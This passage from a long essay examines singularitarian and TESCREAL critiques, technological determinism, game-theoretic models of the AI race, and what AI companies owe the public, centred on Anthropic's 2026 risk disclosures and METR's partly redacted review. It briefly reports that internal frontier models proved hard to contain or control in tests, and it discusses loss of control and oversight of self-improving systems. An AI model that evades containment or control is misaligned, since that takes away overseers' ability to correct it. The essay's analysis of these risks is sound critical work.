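A movement's eugenic ancestry alone proves little. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to support eugenics, and nobody rejects those methods for that reason. Gebru and Torres would answer that the values of eugenics have survived along with its vocabulary. The evidence that singularitarianism shares those values is mixed. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky calls intelligence "the essence of morality", which is close to what they criticise, but he also insists that a singularity must be for everyone, partly because people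 who wanted one for a chosen few would end up "being correctly called Nazis". Early twentieth-century eugenicists had governments sterilise people they judged unfit, while singularitarians mostly hope to raise everyone's abilities. The older danger could return if enhancement were compulsory or only the rich could afford it.

Another objection is that the TESCREAL label hides deep disagreements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative and describes cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism, so the acronym arguably counts one ideology twice. The article defines singularitarianism as the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence in the medium term. That definition makes it only a forecast, which many people who dread superintelligence also accept. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, object that the label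 also leaves out a long socialist tradition of hoping to transform humanity through technology.

Gebru and Torres can reply that these disagreements are about means. Yudkowsky and Soares do not reject superintelligence permanently, and they suggest making people more intelligent as one possible way to solve the safety problem first. But a disagreement about means can matter more than a shared goal. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make the most advanced AI development illegal, while Andreessen regards slowing it down as a kind of killing. A legislator therefore could not predict which policy a witness would support just from knowing that the witness belonged to the bundle.

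## Whether the singularity is inevitable

Many people in the debate over superintelligence think it will arrive whatever anyone decides. This belief is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. By contrast, those who want to ban superintelligence and those who want to build it faster assume that they can change what happens.

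### From "can" to "will" to "must"

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about determinism to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Marx was describing what machines do to a society that already has them. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes a further belief, that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it. Applied to the singularity, determinism combines three claims:

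- People can build superintelligence.
- People will build it.
- Society will have to adapt to it.

Physics and engineering determine whether people can build the technology needed for a singularity, but whether they will build it also depends on money, law and competition. For example, American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, but nobody landed there for more than fifty years afterward, mainly because governments stopped paying for it. Whether society must adapt to a technology is partly a question of values, since people can also restrict or refuse it.

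Singularitarian writers often move from the claim that the singularity can happen to the claim that it will, with little argument. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", though he did give competition as a reason. Horner points out in *Googling the Future* that Kurzweil, in his 2005 book, writes "will" rather than a cautious "may", as in "There will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". Kurzweil also writes that the singularity will "transform the concepts that we rely on", which leads readers to start adapting to it before he has shown that it will happen.

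Some advocates of human enhancement regard dangerous new technologies as inevitable and conclude that people have to change to adapt to them. *On Progress and Reason* quotes Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who for this reason see an "urgent imperative to enhance the moral character of humanity".

According to Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the most common defence of building human-level AI, though it might be lethal, is that it's "just too useful not to build". Some effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, argue that the second law of thermodynamics makes human-level AI inevitable. But that law means only that disorder in an isolated system doesn't decrease, which is true with or without superintelligence.

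Claims that the singularity is inevitable also tend to omit a date. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) accepts that machines may well be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but denies that this is a reason to build them now, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to die today. Borretti suggests asking whether superintelligence is inevitable within a stated number of years. The answer then depends on what particular companies and governments do in that time.

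### Choices, money and technologies in use

Opponents of determinism look for the decisions behind a trend. Cars came to dominate American cities partly because governments built roads for them and required parking spaces. Even Moore's law, Kurzweil's best example of steady progress, was partly a plan. Nordmann (2007) points out in *If and Then* that the computer industry used it as a roadmap, which helped make it come true. Chip designers, equipment makers and software companies all invested on the assumption that the next doubling would arrive on time.

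The historian David Edgerton thinks that determinists also study the wrong thing. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he argues that most histories of technology are histories of innovation. They describe each machine when it is new and then move on to the next, so history looks like a series of inventions that change everything. A history of technologies in use looks different. In an interview with Oxford University Press, Edgerton says that the use of horses on American farms peaked around 1915, by which time innovation-centred histories have moved on to electricity and aeroplanes. He adds that most inventions fail, and that people had alternatives to most of those that succeeded.

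Edgerton applied this view to AI in 2017, in evidence to a House of Lords committee. He said that people invent far more techniques than they can use, so they have to reject most of them. He objected to the idea of governments educating the public about "a future that we already know is going to exist". Computer Weekly reports that he also quoted from a 1963 speech by Harold Wilson about technological revolution, and that he thought it could pass word for word as a speech from 2017.

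Edgerton's approach is a good corrective to forecasts that assume a new AI model will quickly transform the economy, since American workers still used generative AI for only a small share of their working hours in mid-2025. But the number of users is a poor measure of some technologies' importance. Only two nuclear weapons have been used in war, yet nuclear weapons changed relations between the great powers. The singularity hypothesis depends mainly on the use of AI in AI research, which a few companies could take very far before most people noticed.

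### The spread of nuclear weapons

Many countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Sweden ran a serious weapons programme and gave it up, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also helped limit the spread of these weapons.

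Borretti argues that restraint should be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons, because North Korea can build a bomb while only the United States and China are seriously competing for superintelligence. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can track. Similarly, training a leading AI model needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few factories and fill data centres that are hard to hide.

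In other respects AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. A thief can copy a finished model but not a kilogram of plutonium. Companies earn billions from AI, whereas they can't sell bombs to the public, and the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a harmless translation service. Nuclear restraint also came after everyone had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima. The treaty slowed their spread to new countries, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that governments can keep a technology in few hands, but much weaker evidence that they can stop the leaders from advancing.

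### When "if we stop, others will not" is true

The most serious argument for inevitability is that competition leaves companies and countries no choice. Any that stop will fall behind those that don't, so all of them continue, even those that would prefer everyone to stop. This is a claim about incentives, which can differ from case to case.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Each country's security is

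U = m − ψn

where m is its own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for how much the rivalry matters. If safety work slows progress, a country that does more of it loses security whatever its rival does. Both therefore do as little as possible, although both would be safer if they did more. This is a prisoner's dilemma. However, the formula contains no term for a catastrophe, so it leaves out the main reason for stopping.

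*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the catastrophe and reaches a different answer. A simplified example shows why. Suppose two equally advanced countries can each race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −C to each country. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. If only one races, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the racing country wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

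| Cost of catastrophe (C) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.60 | Pause −0.20, race 0.05 | Both race |
| 2 | Pause 0.50, race 0.40 | Pause −0.40, race −0.25 | Both race or both pause |
| 5 | Pause 0.50, race −0.20 | Pause −1.00, race −1.15 | Both pause |

The race argument is correct when C is 1, because racing is better whatever the rival does. When C is 2, each country races only if it expects the other to, so believing the argument can make it true. When C is 5, the argument is false. Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which the leading country pauses but the trailing one races, because it sees a chance to overtake and fears a catastrophe less.

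These decisions depend on what leaders believe about the danger and their rivals, and both beliefs can be wrong. Fear of a German bomb drove the early Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. They find the same three patterns: only racing is stable at low risk, only restraint at high risk, and either one in between. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, two equally advanced firms both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

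λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a yearly rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing. If α − β is 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, restraint is more profitable than racing once the risk exceeds 5 percent a year. That threshold is very high because the firms count only their own lost profits, and anyone who also counted the deaths would want to slow down at a much lower risk.

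In this model, a firm gains no safety by stopping while an equally advanced rival continues, because the rival's AI is just as dangerous. But a firm with a clear lead can reduce the risk by waiting, because the danger comes from its own AI. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

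An agreement can change these incentives if it exposes cheating early. Suppose C is 1, so that both countries would normally race. Suppose also that inspectors catch a cheater quickly, the rival starts racing again, and the cheater's small head start gives it a 60 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12, compared with 0.50 for keeping the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar case for using safeguards built into AI chips to verify agreements. Countries that kept their chips could break such an agreement suddenly, but would struggle to build a large lead.

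Verification could still fail if a country hid a data centre or found a way to train powerful models on far fewer chips. The agreement would also have to include every country able to overtake the others. These difficulties are serious but practical. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a pause by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a reason to seek an agreement that includes China, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

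### Nordmann's "if and then"

Even if a singularity is not inevitable, people must still decide how much attention to give it now. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thinks that writers on future technology often misjudge this because of what he calls the "if and then". They begin a sentence by suggesting that something might become possible and end it with a consequence that demands an immediate response. In doing so they drop the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

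His clearest example is life extension. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates drop this condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Andreessen reasons the same way when he compares slowing AI to murder, because he treats cures that AI might one day find as if they already existed.

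Nordmann makes three objections. The first is that foresight based on this kind of shortcut doesn't deserve to be taken seriously. The second is that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on immortality is taken away from existing technologies such as electrical brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods. The third is that people can't meaningfully judge a radically enhanced humanity, because they can only judge it from the standpoint of their present selves.

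He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked whether the trend was real and then asked how to slow or stop it, rather than starting with the ethics of life in a flooded world.

One of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. In 2006, participants at a workshop noted that brain–computer interfaces had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and that if they kept improving at a similar rate, they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to anything like communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. The best implants now reach about half the speed of ordinary speech, so the forecast was too optimistic, but Nordmann underestimated how far the technology would go. He was right that it wouldn't read thoughts, since the implants decode attempted movements.

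### Small chances and invented numbers

The usual reply to Nordmann is that it can be worth preparing for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. People buy fire insurance, for example, although most houses never burn down. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that superintelligence will kill all 8.3 billion people, and that a $1 billion research programme would cut this risk by a tenth. The programme would save 830,000 lives on average, at about $1,200 each, which is less than most medicine costs per life saved.

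The counter-reply is that insurers can work from records of fires, and no such records exist for superintelligence. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the same programme would save 83 lives on average, at about $12 million each. The figure of a tenth is also a guess. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found such calculations very common. They argue that numbers make speculation seem precise and authoritative in a way that a careful verbal description would not.

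Roussel and colleagues assign a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to racing, based on surveys of researchers. In these surveys, forecasts of human extinction typically centre on about 5 percent, and 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but not a mistake that most of the experts share.

Even if it refuses to estimate the risk, a government that makes no preparations is acting as if the risk were negligible. A better approach is to look for decisions that make sense across the whole range of plausible probabilities. Reporting serious AI incidents takes little effort and is worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is tiny. Halting all advanced development would sacrifice far more, so the case for it needs much stronger evidence. Evidence of how an AI disaster could happen also distinguishes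 this risk from scenarios that merely can't be ruled out.

### Floridi's believers and deniers

In his 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi rejects both sides of the debate, which he describes as rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. "AItheists" believe that computers only manipulate symbols and can never think, so there is nothing to discuss.

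Floridi considers genuine machine intelligence logically possible but "utterly implausible". He agrees that humanity would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but says the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and neither claim is a reason to expect the event. He calls worrying about superintelligence an irresponsible distraction from poverty, war and environmental damage. He thinks the deniers are wrong too, because machines that understand nothing can still transform society by doing more and more tasks better than people. He sees the real danger as humanity itself, which he calls "H.A.L.", for "Humanity At Large".

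Floridi's criticism of the deniers has aged better than his criticism of the believers. He argued that nobody knew how to begin engineering real intelligence, partly because nobody understood the brain. Developers have since built systems that solve famous mathematical problems, and they didn't need to understand the brain to do so. Floridi could answer that these systems still don't think. But if machines can outperform people without thinking, they could also become dangerous without thinking, so his distinction between performance and thinking makes his position less reassuring.

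The charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is partly testable. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms. But the experiments measured only opinions, and existential risk may still draw legislators' time and research funding away from those harms.

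### How the critique stands in 2026

When Nordmann and Floridi wrote, nearly every "if" in the argument for a singularity was speculative. Some no longer are.

| If... | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| machines can do original mathematical research | Fact |
| AI speeds up AI research | Estimated at one company, with a wide margin of error |
| the speed-up becomes self-sustaining | Unknown |
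| machines far surpass people in nearly every field | Forecast |
| people can move their minds into computers | Speculation, with no working method |

Questions that depend on the first two rows, such as who should check research done by machines, are about the present. Nordmann's objection still applies to questions about the legal rights of uploaded people. He also proposed distinguishing reasonable extrapolations from idle ones by asking whether the vision underlies research that people are currently funding. Superintelligence hardly passed this test in 2007. Today companies raise and spend hundreds of billions of dollars partly on the promise of building superintelligence, so by Nordmann's standard the promise deserves scrutiny.

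Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed discussed the chips, energy, money and politics that AI depends on, and that most treated its progress as a given. Their review covers only papers indexed in two academic databases by September 2024, so it misses the recent measurements and most of the debate outside journals. But their criticism still applies to much of the literature. Without those inputs, an account of AI's progress omits the points at which people could intervene.

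Borretti sees the same omission among people who work on AI safety. Those who think superintelligence is inevitable look for ways to live with it, such as a basic income or new institutions, and may never consider preventing it. Preparing for superintelligence is still sensible if it may come anyway. Nordmann's example of a future that people tried to prevent was the flooding of the Netherlands, and the Dutch are both cutting their emissions and strengthening their dykes.

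## What companies owe when they pursue or promote a singularity

The leaders of a few companies decide how fast to build systems that might improve themselves. They have to raise money and beat rivals, but their decisions could affect everyone. Business ethics has two main accounts of what they owe others.

The economist Milton Friedman's shareholder view and the philosopher R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder view both forbid fraud, but they differ over harm to outsiders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can train a model that has a 90 percent chance of doubling its value and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it and costs everyone else $50 trillion. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so on average they gain $0.8 trillion, while everyone else loses $5 trillion before counting any benefit to customers.

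The shareholder view relies on the law to make companies bear such costs, but American law does little to make them do so for the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has passed.

### Forecasts, denials and the value of a firm

A company that persuades investors it is close to a singularity can raise enormous sums. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing by boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. That is about a quarter of the world's yearly output. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public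 offering on record.

Companies can also profit from denying the danger. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum studied how people spread doubt to win political fights, whether or not they share it. His precedents include the tobacco industry, which spent decades promoting uncertainty about whether smoking causes cancer. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest. But he expected large AI companies to have a strong profit motive for playing down the risk and avoiding regulation, and he thought they would probably succeed. The subject is uncertain, and a company could find many sincere sceptics to quote or fund.

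Baum's argument is no reason to dismiss the sceptics. The strength of Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion depends on the evidence for them, not on whether a company finds them convenient. The same applies to warnings, which can also be profitable if they make a product sound powerful or lead to rules that burden competitors.

The heads of the leading AI companies now warn about their own technology, so the campaign of denial that Baum feared has not come from them. His concern applies better to what companies tell investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's securities filing, Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary. He also finds that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without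 it. But the risks listed in the filing do include AI systems acting on their own, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

Part of the difficulty is the form of the document. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, and that lawyers have no settled language for a risk of human extinction. It adds that if the company plays down the risk, it will contradict public statements by Hubinger, its own alignment science lead. But a company can describe the danger plainly without standard wording, and the danger is to investors' lives as well as their money.

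### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's disclosures about the speed of its own research are a harder case, because nobody has shown that any of them was false. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that, to meet it, Anthropic must have reached, or expect to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing, must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up. It therefore matters a good deal whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above 2.

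In August Anthropic published a risk report claiming that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

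METR's criticism is fair. The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it wasn't a lie. But suppose an engineer tells people living below a dam that the water has not yet reached the safe limit, when one gauge reads 98.5 percent of that limit and she thinks the true level may be above it. She has left out what they most need to know. Anthropic could have given the range without revealing any trade secrets.

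According to Cotra, the company's securities filing in early November stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy, because by METR's estimates AI's contribution alone would fall a little short of 2.

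The company's own tests can't settle the matter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that models score too well on the best task-based evaluations for those tests to measure further gains. The company has to rely on judgement and private data instead, which makes outside checking more important.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment of how far AI is speeding up research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

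These terms were better than earlier ones, under which the company could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

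In a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report, saying that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that withholding the details "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

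The reason for the redactions has some force. If the hidden pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make the race faster and more dangerous. But secrecy that protects the public also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company.

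Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk of helping rivals is a strong reason not to publish the report, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few readers bound to secrecy. Confidential sharing is still somewhat risky, because any new reader could leak the report and other parliaments would ask to see it too. A company could reduce that risk by having officials read the report on its premises. If even that is too risky, the public has to take the company's word on a question in which the company has a large financial interest.

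### Imposing risk on people who never agreed

Honestly disclosing the risks of AI wouldn't give a company permission to go ahead, because the people who would suffer include billions who have never bought anything from these companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic disruption among the risks, and calls building AI too fast "reckless".

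Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back. "Many" could mean a small minority of a large workforce, so the report is poor evidence of what most employees think. But an executive who has heard such fears from staff can't later claim to have been unaware of the risk.

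The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposes that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, put up with traffic because they also travel, receive deliveries and call ambulances, under rules that apply to all. This test is more workable than a rule against exposing people to grave danger without their consent, which, taken literally, would forbid almost everything. Airlines fly over people who never agreed to it, and every driver slightly endangers pedestrians.

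AI development meets this test only in part. People everywhere might benefit from new medicines, but the risk is far less reciprocal than in traffic, because hardly anyone can put an AI company in comparable danger. No common rules limit the risk. Elected governments can consent on behalf of their citizens, as they do for nuclear power stations, but a disaster from an American model could kill people in countries that had no vote on developing it.

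A defender of the companies can appeal to expected benefit. If AI is likely to save far more lives than it costs, perhaps people ought to welcome the gamble. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery points this way. The difficulty is that the same gamble can be good for one person and terrible for another. Suppose that someone has L years left to live, that safe AI would add G more, and that AI instead kills everyone at once with probability p. The person gains years on average only if

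p < G/(L + G)

The table shows the highest acceptable risk for an old person and a child.

| If safe AI adds | Person with 8 years left | Child with 75 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 38% | 6% |
| 40 years | 83% | 35% |

With a 20 percent risk and a gain of five years, the old person should accept and the child should refuse. Adding their years together would hide this disagreement. The test also leaves out future generations and the many people who wouldn't stake their lives on an average. Delay also causes deaths, as Andreessen argues, so expected benefit matters, but it doesn't entitle one party to decide for the others.

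Compensation might make up for missing consent. Factories can pay the neighbours whose air they pollute, and AI companies could share their profits with the public. Compensation works reasonably well for lesser harms, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out, if victims can prove the cause. It fails for the worst outcomes, because nobody can compensate the dead and a bankrupt company can't pay anyone.

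A hypothetical insurance premium illustrates how far the companies are from paying for the risk. If a company's work had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion in damage, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's entire revenue, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. The probability is invented, and no insurer could pay such a claim, but a company that takes its own warnings seriously should be able to explain why its true figure is lower.

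In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers build and test their systems. He is right that careful companies can lower the risk. But this also makes them more responsible for the risk that remains, because they could have lowered it further by going more slowly. The usual reply, that a less careful rival would then take the lead, holds only under the conditions set out in the race examples. Even then, it justifies going only as fast as staying ahead requires.

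### Corporate authority over society

A company that decides for everyone how much danger is acceptable is taking on a role people normally expect governments to fill. Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that the pursuit of general AI leads to this. He calls it corporate sovereignty, meaning that the business corporation becomes the final authority over how society is organised.

Davis starts from the claim that technology always serves somebody's purposes. Forecasts of an inevitable singularity, hopeful or fearful, hide those purposes by making AI look like a force of nature. The companies trying to build general AI also run many of the phones, search engines and platforms that people need for work, friendship and politics. They use the money and data from these services to build more AI, which makes people more dependent on the services. The law also helps these companies gain power.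 Davis draws on the geographer Joshua Barkan, who argues that states gave corporations many of the rights of citizens without the matching duties, and so created a power that can undermine the state.

Davis defines the singularity as a total merger of human minds with machines, and he thinks the wish for it comes from very rich men's desire for immortality. A corporation can already outlive its founders. If the founders could upload themselves into its networks, they would never have to pass on their wealth and control. He cites plans for floating settlements outside any country's territory, and Google's barges, as signs that companies may escape government altogether.

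This part of the argument is weak. Google described its barges as a place to show people new technology, and gave them up in 2014. Profit, curiosity and fear of rivals are simpler explanations for the race to build AI than a hope of living forever, though some technology investors do have that hope. Davis also thought general AI was a distant possibility, partly because the systems of 2021 could not understand language. The claim about dependence does not require immortality or uploading, and it has grown stronger as companies have begun to rely on AI for their own research and programming.

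The dispute over METR's report partly supports Davis's point, since a private company is deciding what a parliament may learn about a technology that could affect the whole country. But the company answered the committee within a week, and it had to file public documents before it could sell shares in the United States, so governments still have more power than Davis's account suggests when they choose to use it.

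Shareholders may have little control over an AI company. Mowshowitz finds that a special class of share will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. This protects the founders from investors who put profit above everything else. It also leaves the public dependent on the founders' judgement, with few ways to correct it.

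Whelan, who expected giant technology firms to help create a world with little paid work, argues for an ethics of very large firms. Ordinary business ethics is mostly about how a firm should behave within a given market and legal system. That focus is too narrow for a company that can change the labour market, influence legislation and set the pace of a technology. An AI company's secrets, unlike a bakery's harmless secret recipe, can leave a government unable to judge a national danger, so it seems reasonable that duties of openness should grow with a firm's power.

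One objection to giving giant firms special duties is that it treats them as a kind of government and so makes their power more respectable. Breaking them up or putting them under public control might be better. But splitting one AI company into three could also create three competitors in the AI race. The firms will have this power until governments settle on something else, so it matters how they use it.

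### Proposals to slow or check the companies

Four proposals from 2026 would restrain the companies in different ways.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who could enforce it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | International work on tools to pace automated AI development | Governments, if they agree | No binding agreement |
| White House Accord, September | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Nobody, since it is voluntary | First deadline on 31 December |
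| Lawsuit, November | An end to further frontier development | A California court | Pending |
| Amodei's plan, November | Mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and limits on speed | Governments, if they pass laws | Voluntary steps at Anthropic, no law |

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories know the technology well, and a joint appeal makes sense because a worker who resigns alone is easy to replace. But the tools are useful only if governments agree to use them. Critics can also ask why the signatories keep doing the work they want slowed. The signatories could reply that less worried people would replace them if they left, which is the race argument applied to individuals.

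Amodei called for slower development in September and set out possible legislation on 30 November. According to Ortutay, he wants compulsory risk assessments, tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Governments could block models whose abilities exceeded their safety measures. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

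The most distinctive part of the plan is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

Ord's work on generation times shows how such a rule could slow self-improvement. If one round of self-improvement takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 8 percent and a 90-day wait by about half. If rounds shrink to one month, the same waits lengthen them by 47 percent and 300 percent. The rule therefore has the strongest effect when self-improvement is fastest. Ord also proves that a minimum wait rules out infinite growth in a finite time. But the rule doesn't limit how much each round gains, and a company might avoid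 it by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A model that customers can't use may still help the company build its successor, so only the training delay and the waiting period directly slow self-improvement.

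These steps go further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. They cost the company something, though perhaps not much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading doesn't show why, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

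David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Such rules can help large firms by imposing fixed costs. If testing cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a firm with sales of $20 million would have to close. Sacks's accusation is much weaker if the rules apply only to models that cost far more than $50 million to train, because small firms don't build them.

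Karpf raises a related objection. He agrees that AI's future is not inevitable and that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he asks why the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown could preserve its lead. Anthropic's lobbying gave critics another reason for suspicion. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that a confidential bill the company had circulated in Congress did not require evaluators to be licensed. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, and Amodei's November plan does mention licensed testers.

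The proposer's motives don't determine whether a rule is good, just as a company's interest in scepticism doesn't prove the sceptics wrong. But those motives are a reason to let other people write the details. If Anthropic's rivals and critics helped draft the law and a public agency enforced it, that would answer most of the charge of regulatory capture.

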